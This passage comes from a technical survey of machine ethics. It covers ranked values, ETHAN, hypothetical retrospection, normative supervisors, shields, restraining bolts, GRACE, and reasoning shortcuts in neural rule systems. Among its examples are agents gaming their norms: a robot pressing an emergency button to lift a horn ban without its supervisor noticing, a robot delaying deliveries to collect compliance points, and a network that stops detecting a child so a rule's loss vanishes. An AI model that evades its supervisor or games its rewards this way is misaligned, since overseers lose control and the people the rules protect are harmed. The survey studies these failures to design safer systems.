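| Broken hip | 50 | 60 | stay silent | sound the alarm |
| Bruise | 2 | 60 | stay silent | sound the alarm |

Many people would object to the first row, where the robot using the sum lets someone break a hip so that 60 others can sleep, and to the second, where the robot using the ranking wakes 60 sick people to prevent a bruise. Even if the weight of a broken hip is raised to 1,000, the robot using the sum will let someone break a hip rather than wake 1,001 patients. Moving bruises to a level below sleep corrects the ranking here, but the robot would then let any number of people be bruised rather than wake one patient.

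The ranking also treats each value as either satisfied or broken. Once the robot has woken one patient, "nobody is woken" is broken, and the ranking gives the robot no reason to avoid waking the other 59. Similarly, a ten-second wait and an hour's wait both make *delayed* true, so at level 2 the robot will annoy people to save ten seconds. Grandi and colleagues concede that their system is less able to express values that tend to be satisfied by degree.

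Designers can combine the two methods, as weak constraints do by applying weighted penalties within ranked levels. This suits cases where some harms are comparable and others are not. GenEth, the program that learns principles from ethicists, scores each option on several ethical features and applies thresholds to the differences between the options' scores. Its principle can allow a large loss of privacy to avoid a smaller loss of safety, without giving safety absolute priority.

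### ETHAN and what its proof covers

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used a ranking in ETHAN, their agent for unmanned aircraft. ETHAN normally follows plans that its developers have checked against the Rules of the Air. If no such plan is available, or the current one is not working, it requests alternatives from an external planner, which returns each plan with a list of the principles it might violate. ETHAN then uses its ranking to choose the best plan, leaving out any it has already tried for the same goal.

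In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. A higher number means a more serious violation.

| Plan | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damaging itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damaging itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

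To compare two plans, ETHAN ignores the principles that both violate and rejects the plan that violates the most serious of the rest. For example, an aircraft low on fuel could land on an empty public road or in a field with power lines. Either landing might damage critical infrastructure, which ranks 4, but the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which ranks 3, so ETHAN chooses the road.

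The developers used a third scenario for verification, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching ETHAN's turns. ETHAN turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, then left, and finally returns to base. The developers let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so that any plan might succeed or fail, and the model checker examined every possible sequence. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to verify each of four properties. Together, these properties establish that if ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle, every other plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious.

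These properties do not quite guarantee the best choice. Returning to base and making an emergency landing both risk a collision with an aircraft, but the landing also violates two other principles. The four properties would still hold if ETHAN tried the landing first, because both plans have the same worst violation. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that ETHAN always chooses the most ethical option. Dennis's later slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe a check that left the plans anonymous and tried every combination of violated principles.

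All of this assumes that the lists attached to the plans are correct. The prototype had no general planner, so its developers wrote the plans and their lists by hand for each scenario. Suppose a real planner failed to detect the person beside the runway. Turning right would then seem to risk only the aircraft, so ETHAN would choose it over turning left and might hit the person. The proof would still hold, because it concerns only how ETHAN chooses among the plans as described. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) acknowledge this limit in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, saying that the agent provably chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

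The ranking can be wrong too. The program code printed in the first ETHAN paper lists the four runway principles in reverse order, presumably by mistake. Under the convention in the paper's text, that order would send the aircraft into the manned one. A model checker would catch the error if someone had written the intended order into the property separately, but the check would succeed if they had copied the order from the code.

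### When outcomes are uncertain

The lists also leave out how likely each violation is, so a remote chance of hitting a person counts the same as a near certainty. Grandi, Lorini and Parker's *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* considers a robot that does not know what others will do. An optimistic robot compares plans by their best possible outcomes, and a pessimistic one by their worst. Neither uses probabilities, so a pessimistic robot may reject a good plan because of a very unlikely disaster.

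Hypothetical retrospection takes probabilities into account. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people facing an uncertain choice should imagine looking back on it from each possible outcome. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they can still defend the choice, because they had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If they take the apple, they cannot defend passing up that chance.

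Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. List the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities.
2. Look for objections to each outcome. There is an objection if an outcome of another action avoids a violation that this one involves, and the other action also made that violation less likely in advance. When the principle is to maximise value, there is an objection if an outcome of another action is better and that action also had the higher expected value.
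3. For each action, add up the probabilities of the outcomes that face no objection. Choose the action with the highest total, which is called its acceptability.

In the worked example, a student logs onto a university's automated library the night before a test. The system's records show that all the other students have borrowed the same book. The system can use their data to recommend the book, or ignore the data. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student will use it. The student's chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it. There is a 0.05 chance that the other students will find out that their data was used.

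So the student's chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 after a recommendation and 0.3 otherwise. If passing is worth 1 and nothing else counts, recommending faces no objection. Ignoring the book faces one whenever the student fails, because a recommendation might have led to a pass and made one more likely. The acceptability of recommending is 1 and that of ignoring is 0.3. The choice changes once discovery counts for enough:

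| Value if the others find out | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

Kolker and colleagues then set the value of discovery back to 0 and add a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule, so every outcome faces an objection and the acceptability of recommending is 0. Ignoring the book still faces an objection if the student fails, but its acceptability is 0.3, so the system ignores the book.

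This last verdict hardly depends on the stakes. Because recommending has an acceptability of 0, ignoring would still be chosen if the student's chance of passing without a recommendation were one in a thousand, or if passing were worth a million instead of 1. That may be right for data protection, but few people would accept it if the book were a medical manual and the student were trying to save someone's life.

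The procedure also lets some benefits count immeasurably more than others, which brings back the problem with strict rankings. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that if a holiday is in a higher class than apples, the agent would give up a free apple every day for the slightest chance of the holiday.

The 2025 paper extends the procedure from single choices to whole policies and lets stakeholders rank the moral theories, with ties allowed. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will receive more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he immediately steals insulin from his neighbour Carla's house, he survives with probability 0.75, but Carla dies with probability 0.25. With each death valued at −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting both hours has one of −8.4. Stealing is therefore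 better under a theory concerned only with welfare, and waiting is better under a strict ban on theft, so the choice of plan depends on how stakeholders rank the two theories.

### Who sets the ranking

Most of this work leaves the ranking to somebody else. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024), which also uses ranked values, treats their source as outside its scope. ETHAN follows a policy written by others. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. These groups may want different things. For example, a hospital's managers may care most about punctual deliveries, and its patients about uninterrupted sleep.

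Small changes to the ranking of priorities can reverse the outcome. Grandi, Lorini and Parker describe a childcare robot with one toy and two children. Its first priority is that each child should have a toy, its second is that nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and its third is that both children should have the same number of toys. With this ranking, the robot gives the toy to one child. If the first and third priorities swap places, it keeps the toy so that both children equally have none. A parent might well rank fairness first without expecting this result.

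Agreement among stakeholders does not guarantee a correct system either. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting stakeholders' values is not enough, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. Dennis's slides include a smart home that refuses to evacuate people during a fire. Its designers gave safety a value of 10 and making people leave the house a value of −1, which seems reasonable because people don't want to be turned out for no reason. But the home also followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using something bad as the means to a good end. An evacuation keeps people safe by making them leave, which counts as bad, so the doctrine rules it out. Stakeholders could easily have approved both the values and the doctrine, and they would have noticed the problem only by trying the system on a fire. Dennis recommends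 testing particular cases and basic safety requirements as well as checking that the program follows its theory.

Some conflicts should go to a person, particularly when the ranking doesn't settle them or the result depends on a doubtful number. In the library case, changing the value of discovery from −5 to −4 would reverse the decision, and a librarian could ask the other students whether they mind. ETHAN has no time to consult anyone when its brakes fail. The robot may also be unable to tell that it has a conflict, because that is hard to compute, so a practical approach is to call someone if it hasn't found a plan that obeys every rule within a set time. The person then needs to know which values each available plan would violate.

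Asking for help is also an action with consequences, and the planner should evaluate it like any other. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot running GenEth that has six possible actions, including notifying an overseer, and compares them all by the same principle. If Hal relied on such a system and it waited an hour for a reply, he would have a 0.6 chance of dying before the reply came. The designer therefore has to specify how long the robot may wait and what it does if nobody answers.

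## Applying explicit norms to a learned policy

A planner can follow a new rule as soon as someone adds it to the search, but a policy that a robot has learned by trial and error contains no rules to edit. Typically, the policy scores each available action by estimating the total future reward for taking it, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Even if a neural network produces the scores, the robot's operators can filter its actions before it carries them out, or change the rewards and retrain the policy.

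### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wanted learning agents to cope with changing values, apparent contradictions between ethical requirements, and situations where the agent cannot comply. Their normative supervisor is a separate program that checks the agent's options at every step. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it works:

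1. The supervisor translates the current state into facts, such as *theatre* and *emergency*.
2. It adds the norms as defeasible rules, together with the definitions they rely on. It also adds that the agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action prohibits all the others.
3. A theorem prover derives which actions are prohibited.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score among the rest.
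5. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each by how much of the set of norms it would violate, and the agent chooses among those that violate least.

Suppose there is an emergency near the theatre, and the learned policy scores *horn* at 9, *ask* at 6 and *wait* at 2. The prover derives that the horn is prohibited, so the robot asks. Now suppose the person in the way is a patient whom the robot must not disturb, and waiting would block a fire exit. Sounding the horn would violate two norms, while asking and waiting would violate one each. If the supervisor only counts violations, it removes the horn, and the robot asks because asking scores higher than waiting. The choice between disturbing a patient and blocking a fire exit then depends on the learned scores, which reflect only the task.

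The supervisor needs a way to label each state with facts, but it doesn't need to predict what the agent's actions will do. The hospital can change a norm without retraining the robot, although a policy trained without the norm may perform badly under it.

### Training with the supervisor's verdicts

Neufeld's 2022 paper also uses the supervisor during training. Whenever the agent takes an action that the prover finds prohibited, it receives a penalty of −1. The agent learns two scores for each action, *Q*_task for the expected reward from its task and *Q*_norm for the expected total of penalties. One version of the agent then takes the action with the highest value of

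*Q*_task + *w* · *Q*_norm

where *w* is a positive weight. Another ranks the actions by *Q*_norm first and uses *Q*_task only to break ties.

The size of the penalty does not affect which policies have the best norm score. A penalty of −2 would double every policy's total and leave their order unchanged. But in the first version, somebody still has to find a weight *w* large enough to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the norms.

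Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man, with a 5 × 3 grid and one ghost. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent. Under two definitions, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Training | Supervisor during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
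|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Task and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked versions gave identical results. With training alone, Pac-Man still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven. The mathematical guarantee covers only the best possible policy, which an agent may not have reached after 9,000 games. Filtering alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because it had never learned how to win within the rules. Combining training and filtering worked best, and the one remaining violation was an accident in which Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

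In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agents estimated their scores from a short list of game features. In the ranked version, Pac-Man stayed where he started, since he could not break a norm there.

The features caused another problem when Neufeld added permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The weighted agent kept avoiding both because its features recorded only how many ghosts were nearby. After Neufeld gave each ghost its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. An agent cannot learn an exception if its inputs don't distinguish the exempt cases from the rest, even when the supervisor applies the exception correctly.

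The training signal also handles contrary-to-duty norms badly. Suppose a robot must stop at a door and, if it does not, must at least slow down. Because it can take only one action, the duty to stop prohibits both slowing down and continuing at full speed. The robot receives the same penalty for either, so it has no moral incentive to slow down. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) later set out to improve these techniques and extend them to more kinds of norms.

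### Looking beyond the next action

In the larger maze, Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. An agent trained only on the task ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under supervision, while one trained with the norms ate 34 without a supervisor. The difference is small, but Neufeld plausibly explains it by noting that the supervisor reacts only when a prohibited action is available, and by then it may be too late to avoid a violation.

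An example with three states shows the problem. The hospital robot is in a lobby and has to reach a ward. It can take a long corridor or a short cut through a one-way door, which leads to the entrance of the operating theatre. The robot must not go through the theatre or block its entrance.

| State | Action | Next state | Minutes | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | go round | ward | 6 | no |
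| Lobby | take the short cut | theatre entrance | 1 | no |
| Theatre entrance | go through | ward | 2 | yes |
| Theatre entrance | wait | theatre entrance | 1 | yes |

Both actions in the lobby are permitted, so the supervisor removes neither. A policy trained to save time takes the shortcut, and the robot then has to break a rule.

A shield avoids this by looking ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018, and a basic shield can be computed as follows:

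1. Mark every state in which all the available actions are prohibited.
2. Forbid every action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark any state that now has no permitted action, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

The first step marks the theatre entrance and the second forbids the shortcut, so the robot takes the long corridor. If builders close that corridor, the third step marks the lobby too. Hospital staff then know, before the robot sets out, that it cannot make the delivery without breaking a rule.

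This shield needs a model of the environment that lists every state that could follow each action. The model doesn't need rewards, and it doesn't need probabilities if the shield must exclude every possible violation. But if the model shows the one-way door as an ordinary door, the robot appears to have a way back and the shield permits the short cut. Excluding every possible violation can also leave the robot with no permitted action, because almost any movement in a busy hospital carries some risk. Probabilistic shields tolerate small risks, but someone has to estimate the probabilities and decide how much risk is acceptable.

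Training with penalties can teach the robot to do the same without a model. In the example, the short cut leads to at least one penalty and going round leads to none. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points minus one for each minute. The short cut followed by the theatre earns 7 points but incurs one penalty, while going round earns 4 points. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the weighted agent learns to go round if *w* is more than 3. It has to discover the penalty by trying the short cut, so it should do this part of its training in simulation.

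### Restraining bolts

The supervisor's verdict depends on the current state, but some norms depend on what happened earlier. Restraining bolts, named after a device that enforces obedience in *Star Wars* robots, can handle these norms. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, in which an outside authority writes conditions in temporal logic and attaches rewards to them. The authority and the agent can describe the world in different terms. For example, the robot's policy might use distances and speeds, while the hospital's bolt records only whether the horn has sounded and whether the staff know.

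The bolt turns each condition into a finite automaton, like the one that tracked the duty to alert the staff. The learner receives the automaton's current state as an extra input, so the robot can act differently depending on whether it still has to alert someone.

Rewarding compliance can encourage unwanted behaviour, because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm does not apply. A robot that earned points for every minute without a violation might delay its deliveries to collect more points. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore penalised violations instead in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). The automaton also resets after each violation, so a second violation brings another penalty.

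Designers of these bolts at first chose the penalties by trial and error. A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* how to calculate them from a ranking of the norms. In their example, a merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The only route to the market passes through one such area. With the calculated penalties, the merchant crosses that area but avoids a second one that would lead to more goods.

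The penalty was 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though avoiding danger was the less important norm. This is presumably because the merchant already earns money by reaching the market, whereas the second dangerous area offers extra profit. An auditor who took the penalties as a measure of moral importance would rank the two norms in the wrong order.

The agent also learns a separate score for each norm, so its operators can suspend or restore a norm without retraining the agent. In another test, the merchant was not allowed to cut wood until a permission took effect after 15 steps. It left the first tree alone and cut the second. But calculating penalties becomes impractical as the number of states grows. For the two norms about the market and the dangerous areas, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

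In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extended restraining bolts to neural networks by searching for good penalties instead of calculating them. They also abandoned strict rankings of norms. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never drive, since any journey carries some risk. Their search allows slightly more violations of a major norm if this greatly reduces violations of a minor one.

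They tested this with two conflicting norms in Pac-Man: he must eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, and he must not eat any ghosts. The first norm takes priority, so the best he can do is eat exactly one. An agent trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed to eat a ghost in time in 3.6% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game. An agent trained with DQN, another common algorithm, missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18% of all games. When the researchers added a contrary-to-duty norm requiring Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, the PPO agent broke it about three times in 1,000 games. Without any norms, the agent would have broken that requirement more than three times per game.

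### The price of a constraint

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) measures how much reward a system loses by following a norm. The system models its task as a Markov decision process and has a moral principle that accepts or rejects whole policies. The principle might forbid certain states, or limit the total penalty for neglected duties. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those the principle accepts. The "price of morality" is the difference between the expected reward of this policy and that of the best policy overall.

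For the robot in the lobby, the best policy scores 7 points and the best permitted one scores 4, so following the principle loses 3 points, or three minutes. The hospital can decide whether that delay is acceptable before it uses the robot. If the long corridor is closed, no policy starting from the lobby satisfies the principle, and the designers have to change the building, the task or the rules. The method needs a complete model, including probabilities and rewards, which designers often don't have when they choose reinforcement learning.

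The Pac-Man experiments give rougher estimates because they compare trained agents, not the best possible policies. In the 2026 study, a DQN agent without norms ate an average of 3.7 ghosts per game and scored 1,490. An agent trained not to eat ghosts ate 0.009 and scored 869, a loss of 621 points. At 200 points each, 3.7 ghosts are worth about 740 points, which is more than the whole loss. The agent trained not to eat ghosts also won more games, 93% compared with 84%.

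In the 2022 experiment, supervision reduced the average score of the agent trained only on its task by 417 points but did not reduce that of the agent trained with the norms. Most of the apparent loss in score came from imposing the norm on an agent that had not trained with it.

### From stakeholders' norms to a trained agent

The supervisor and the restraining bolts require norms and exceptions that somebody has already written. In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes a pipeline that includes writing them. Alcaraz compares a learning agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and its supervisor to his companion Jiminy Cricket.

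Several advisers represent stakeholders who may disagree, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each contributes arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For example, one norm for a simulated taxi forbids speeding. A medical emergency might be a reason to set it aside, and a nearby school might be a reason to reinstate it. A symbolic program decides from these arguments whether the norm applies, and the agent learns from those decisions as well as from its task. Because such reasons are hard to list by hand, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

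Alcaraz's thesis also identifies the danger of norm avoidance, in which the agent finds ways around the norms. Suppose the hospital robot learns that pressing an emergency button lifts the ban on its horn. It then presses the button and sounds the horn whenever someone is in the way, and a supervisor that checks only the horn finds no violation. The designer could penalise any action that cancels a norm, but this would also punish a robot that pressed the button because a patient was in cardiac arrest. His tests vary whether the agent or an outside event cancels the norm, and whether a second goal requires the agent to cancel it. He tests each part of the pipeline but leaves complex environments and formal guarantees to future work.

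### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue against combining goals and norms in a single function, for example by adding penalties to an agent's rewards. They call this flattening. If a flattened agent does something wrong, an auditor cannot tell whether it had the wrong norm or gave the norm too little weight. People affected by the decision have no rule to challenge, and testers have to examine the whole policy because they cannot test the moral part separately.

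GRACE divides the agent into a moral module, a decision module and a guard. The moral module uses explicit rules to derive which kinds of action, such as "protect this information", are permissible. The decision module, which can be a neural network or a language model, chooses a specific action of one of those kinds. The guard checks the action and can block it. The decision module receives the moral module's constraints before it chooses an action, whereas Arkin's governor examines an attack only after the robot has proposed it.

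A moral adviser, either a person or a committee, teaches the moral module by correcting individual cases. Each correction states what the agent should have done and why. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's wishes.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module allows only actions that protect it, and the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds reporting such risks as a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule that applied in that case.

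The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The new rule outranks privacy but is not ranked against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits the therapist either to report the risk or to respect the request. The decision module chooses between them using its estimate of the danger and its own goals. This is the most serious moral decision in the example, and the design was supposed to relieve the decision module of such decisions. The adviser can correct the ranking afterwards, but that may be too late for this patient. A safer design would send unranked conflicts to a person, or use a cautious default until somebody ranks the rules.

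Some checks are also harder for the guard than others. If the therapist calls a number to report the risk, the guard can check whether the number belongs to an emergency service. Checking whether a conversation respects a patient's autonomy is much harder, and Jahn and colleagues accept that some checks will be probabilistic at best.

The therapist is only a worked example. The team cites two proof-of-concept programs that apply GRACE to reinforcement learning and to language models, and is developing a complete version. The team has not yet measured how much performance the system loses, how reliably it follows its norms, or how well it learns from real advisers.

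### Graded compliance

A filter that only permits or forbids actions suits some norms better than others. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, argue that norms such as fairness, privacy and social acceptability resist strict logical definition, and propose adjusting an agent's actions by degrees. Their filter replaces the action *u*₀ proposed by the policy with the action *u* that minimises

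‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + *η* · Ψ(*u*)

The first term is the squared distance from the original action. Ψ is a weighted sum of how much the action violates each norm, and *η* is the strength of the correction.

Suppose the hospital robot wants to travel at 2 metres per second where the limit is 1, and Ψ is the excess speed. With *η* = 1, the filter slows the robot only to 1.5 metres per second. *η* must be at least 2 to bring it down to the limit. Batzorig and colleagues describe the correction as the smallest one that restores acceptable behaviour, but a low *η* can leave a violation in place. Some actions also have no acceptable intermediate version. For example, disclosing half of a diagnosis still breaches confidentiality.

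The filter does not need the environment model that a shield requires. But its one-step form would allow the short cut to the theatre entrance, because that action violates no norm. Batzorig and colleagues also give a version that adds up expected violations over several future steps, but the system then has to predict the results of its actions.

In their main simulation, four agents moved to separate destinations in a shared space. The researchers counted how often any two came too close.

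| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent's own norms | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Norms for pairs of agents added | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Norms for the whole group added | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from adding norms about pairs of agents. A binary filter could also enforce a minimum distance, and the paper does not compare its method with shields, so the experiment does not show that graded correction works better.

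### Training values into the model

Developers often train norms directly into language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI instead has a model judge answers against written principles.

This approach is most useful where the other methods depend on complete lists. Designers don't have to specify every relevant fact or foresee every exception, and the model can use distinctions that no rule mentions. A model that has learned to avoid disturbing a sleeping patient might also avoid sounding a siren, even if no rule forbids it, whereas one trained only on its task would use any gap in its filter.

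Jahn and colleagues object that a learned model's reasoning is hidden, so its decisions can't be justified transparently. They also cite Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. It predicted people's verdicts accurately but had systematic biases. A developer who finds such a bias can't remove it by deleting a rule, and retraining may change other behaviour.

The model's own values still matter when separate rules constrain it. When GRACE permits the therapist either to report a suicidal patient or to respect the patient's request, what the model has learned about patients will influence which of the two it does.

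## Connecting the rules to neural perception

A rule about pedestrians protects only the people a car's neural network recognises as pedestrians. Grounding is the link between a term in a rule, such as "pedestrian", and the sensor data or text it refers to. In the planning examples, a modeller supplied facts such as *theatre* and *blocked* before the search began. A robot with a camera has to derive such facts from its images. A shield, or the moral module in GRACE, can act only on the facts that the network outputs.

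Errors add up when a rule uses several terms. Suppose a rule's terms are "child", "emergency" and "operating theatre", and the network recognises each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three terms are right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. Independence is doubtful, because a dirty lens can cause several errors at once, but the figure must be between 85% and 95%. Some of these errors don't change the verdict. The others are hard to notice because the program applies the rule correctly to the wrong facts.

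The errors may also affect some people more than others. If a network detects people with dark skin less reliably, the rule protects them less, even though it does not mention skin colour.

### Applying the rule to the network's outputs

A designer can connect rules to a network by adding a reasoning layer, which applies the rules to the network's outputs whenever the system makes a decision. Suppose a robot has the rule "if a child is near, no horn", and the network gives a probability of 0.3 that a child is near. If the layer counts a child as present only above 0.5, the rule does not apply and the robot may sound its horn.

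The layer can also keep the probabilities. DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, computes

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *c*) · P(*c* | *x*)

where *x* is the image, *y* is a decision, and the sum runs over every combination *c* of the concepts, meaning the terms the rules use. Given a combination of concepts, any decision that breaks the rules has probability zero. In the example, the probability that the rule forbids the horn is 0.3, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough to keep the robot silent. A threshold of 0.05 would protect more children, but the robot would spend more time asking people to move.

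The reasoning layer guarantees that the decision fits the reported concepts. It cannot tell whether the report is true.

### Turning the rule into a training loss

The alternative is to turn the rule into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce, so that the network learns to obey. Suppose one network estimates a probability of 0.3 that a child is near and gives a probability of 0.8 to sounding the horn. If the two are independent, the robot breaks the rule with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it obeys:

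−ln(1 − 0.24) = 0.27

Training changes each probability in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises with that probability. With *c* for the child and *h* for the horn, the slopes are

- for the child: *h* / (1 − *ch*) = 0.8 / 0.76 = 1.05
- for the horn: *c* / (1 − *ch*) = 0.3 / 0.76 = 0.39

Training therefore pushes more strongly toward not seeing the child than toward not sounding the horn. If each step subtracts a tenth of the slope, the values change as follows.

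| Step | Child | Horn | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

After three steps the loss has almost disappeared. The robot is nearly as likely to sound its horn as before, but it no longer detects the child. In practice, other training data would counteract this, particularly images with labelled children.

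*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) studies the same failure with handwritten digits. The network gets no labelled examples of the digit 6. Instead it gets the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and then it never learns what a 6 looks like.

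One remedy is to train the child detector on labelled images first and then prevent the rule's loss from changing it, so that the loss can improve only the choice of action. Somebody must label the images, and the rule can't then improve the network's perception. Adding a reasoning layer after training with the loss does not solve the problem, because if the network has learned not to detect the child, the layer will not block the harmful action.

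Another remedy is to change how the loss measures "child and horn". Takemura and Inoue compare three versions of fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Applied to the horn rule, with the same logarithm, they give these slopes:

| Logic | Value of "child and horn" | Slope for child | Slope for horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Gödel (the smaller value) | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0 |
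| Łukasiewicz (the sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative) | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Gödel logic is the worst choice here because its gradient acts only on the child value. Łukasiewicz logic divides the gradient equally between the child and horn values, but the gradient is zero once the two add up to 1 or less. With 0.15 for the child and 0.8 for the horn, the loss is zero, so training does not correct a robot that is likely to sound its horn despite a 15% chance that a child is nearby.

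Takemura and Inoue's own method uses the Łukasiewicz version and matches each output of the network to exactly one statement in the logic program, so a violation can be traced directly to the outputs that caused it. They report that this significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit task. The method still does not show whether the network was wrong about the child or the horn.

### Reasoning shortcuts

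A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a term while making every decision correctly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and that learns from images labelled only with the correct action. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian, the car still stops whenever it should.

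The engineers then install the network in an ambulance, with the additional rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency.

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | goes | goes |
| Red light | red light | stops | goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops | drives at the pedestrian |
| Both | red light | stops | drives at the pedestrian |

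A more careful rule does not help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem, describes a vehicle that may proceed in an emergency only if no pedestrians are on the street. The network wrongly reports that there are none, so the vehicle proceeds.

A reasoning shortcut is a learned interpretation of the concepts that fits the training labels as well as any other, but differs from the intended one. More training images of the same kind cannot remove it, because it fits those equally well. Shortcuts also make explicit rules less useful for explaining the car's decisions and proving that it behaves correctly. If the network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the system will report a red light when asked why the car stopped for a pedestrian. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would cover only what the network classifies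 as a pedestrian.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) shows how to count the possible readings when the training data contain every combination of concepts. If *n* combinations lead to the same correct action, the network can assign any of them to each of the *n* corresponding scenes, which gives *n*ⁿ readings for that action. The total is the product of these counts over all the actions. In the driving case, one combination leads to going and three lead to stopping, so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 readings, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

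The designers can reduce the number by labeling the concepts in some scenes, or by requiring the network to describe each scene well enough for a second network to reconstruct it, which forces different scenes to get different descriptions.

| Training for the driving case | Readings that fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 3³ = 27 |
| With concept labels for one kind of stopping scene | 3² = 9 |
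| With reconstruction | 3! = 6 |
| With both | 2! = 2 |

Reconstruction alone still allows the network to swap pedestrians and red lights. If the task is to decide whether an odd number of three yes-or-no concepts are true, the network can map inputs to concepts in 65,536 ways and still always answer correctly. Reconstruction reduces this to 576.

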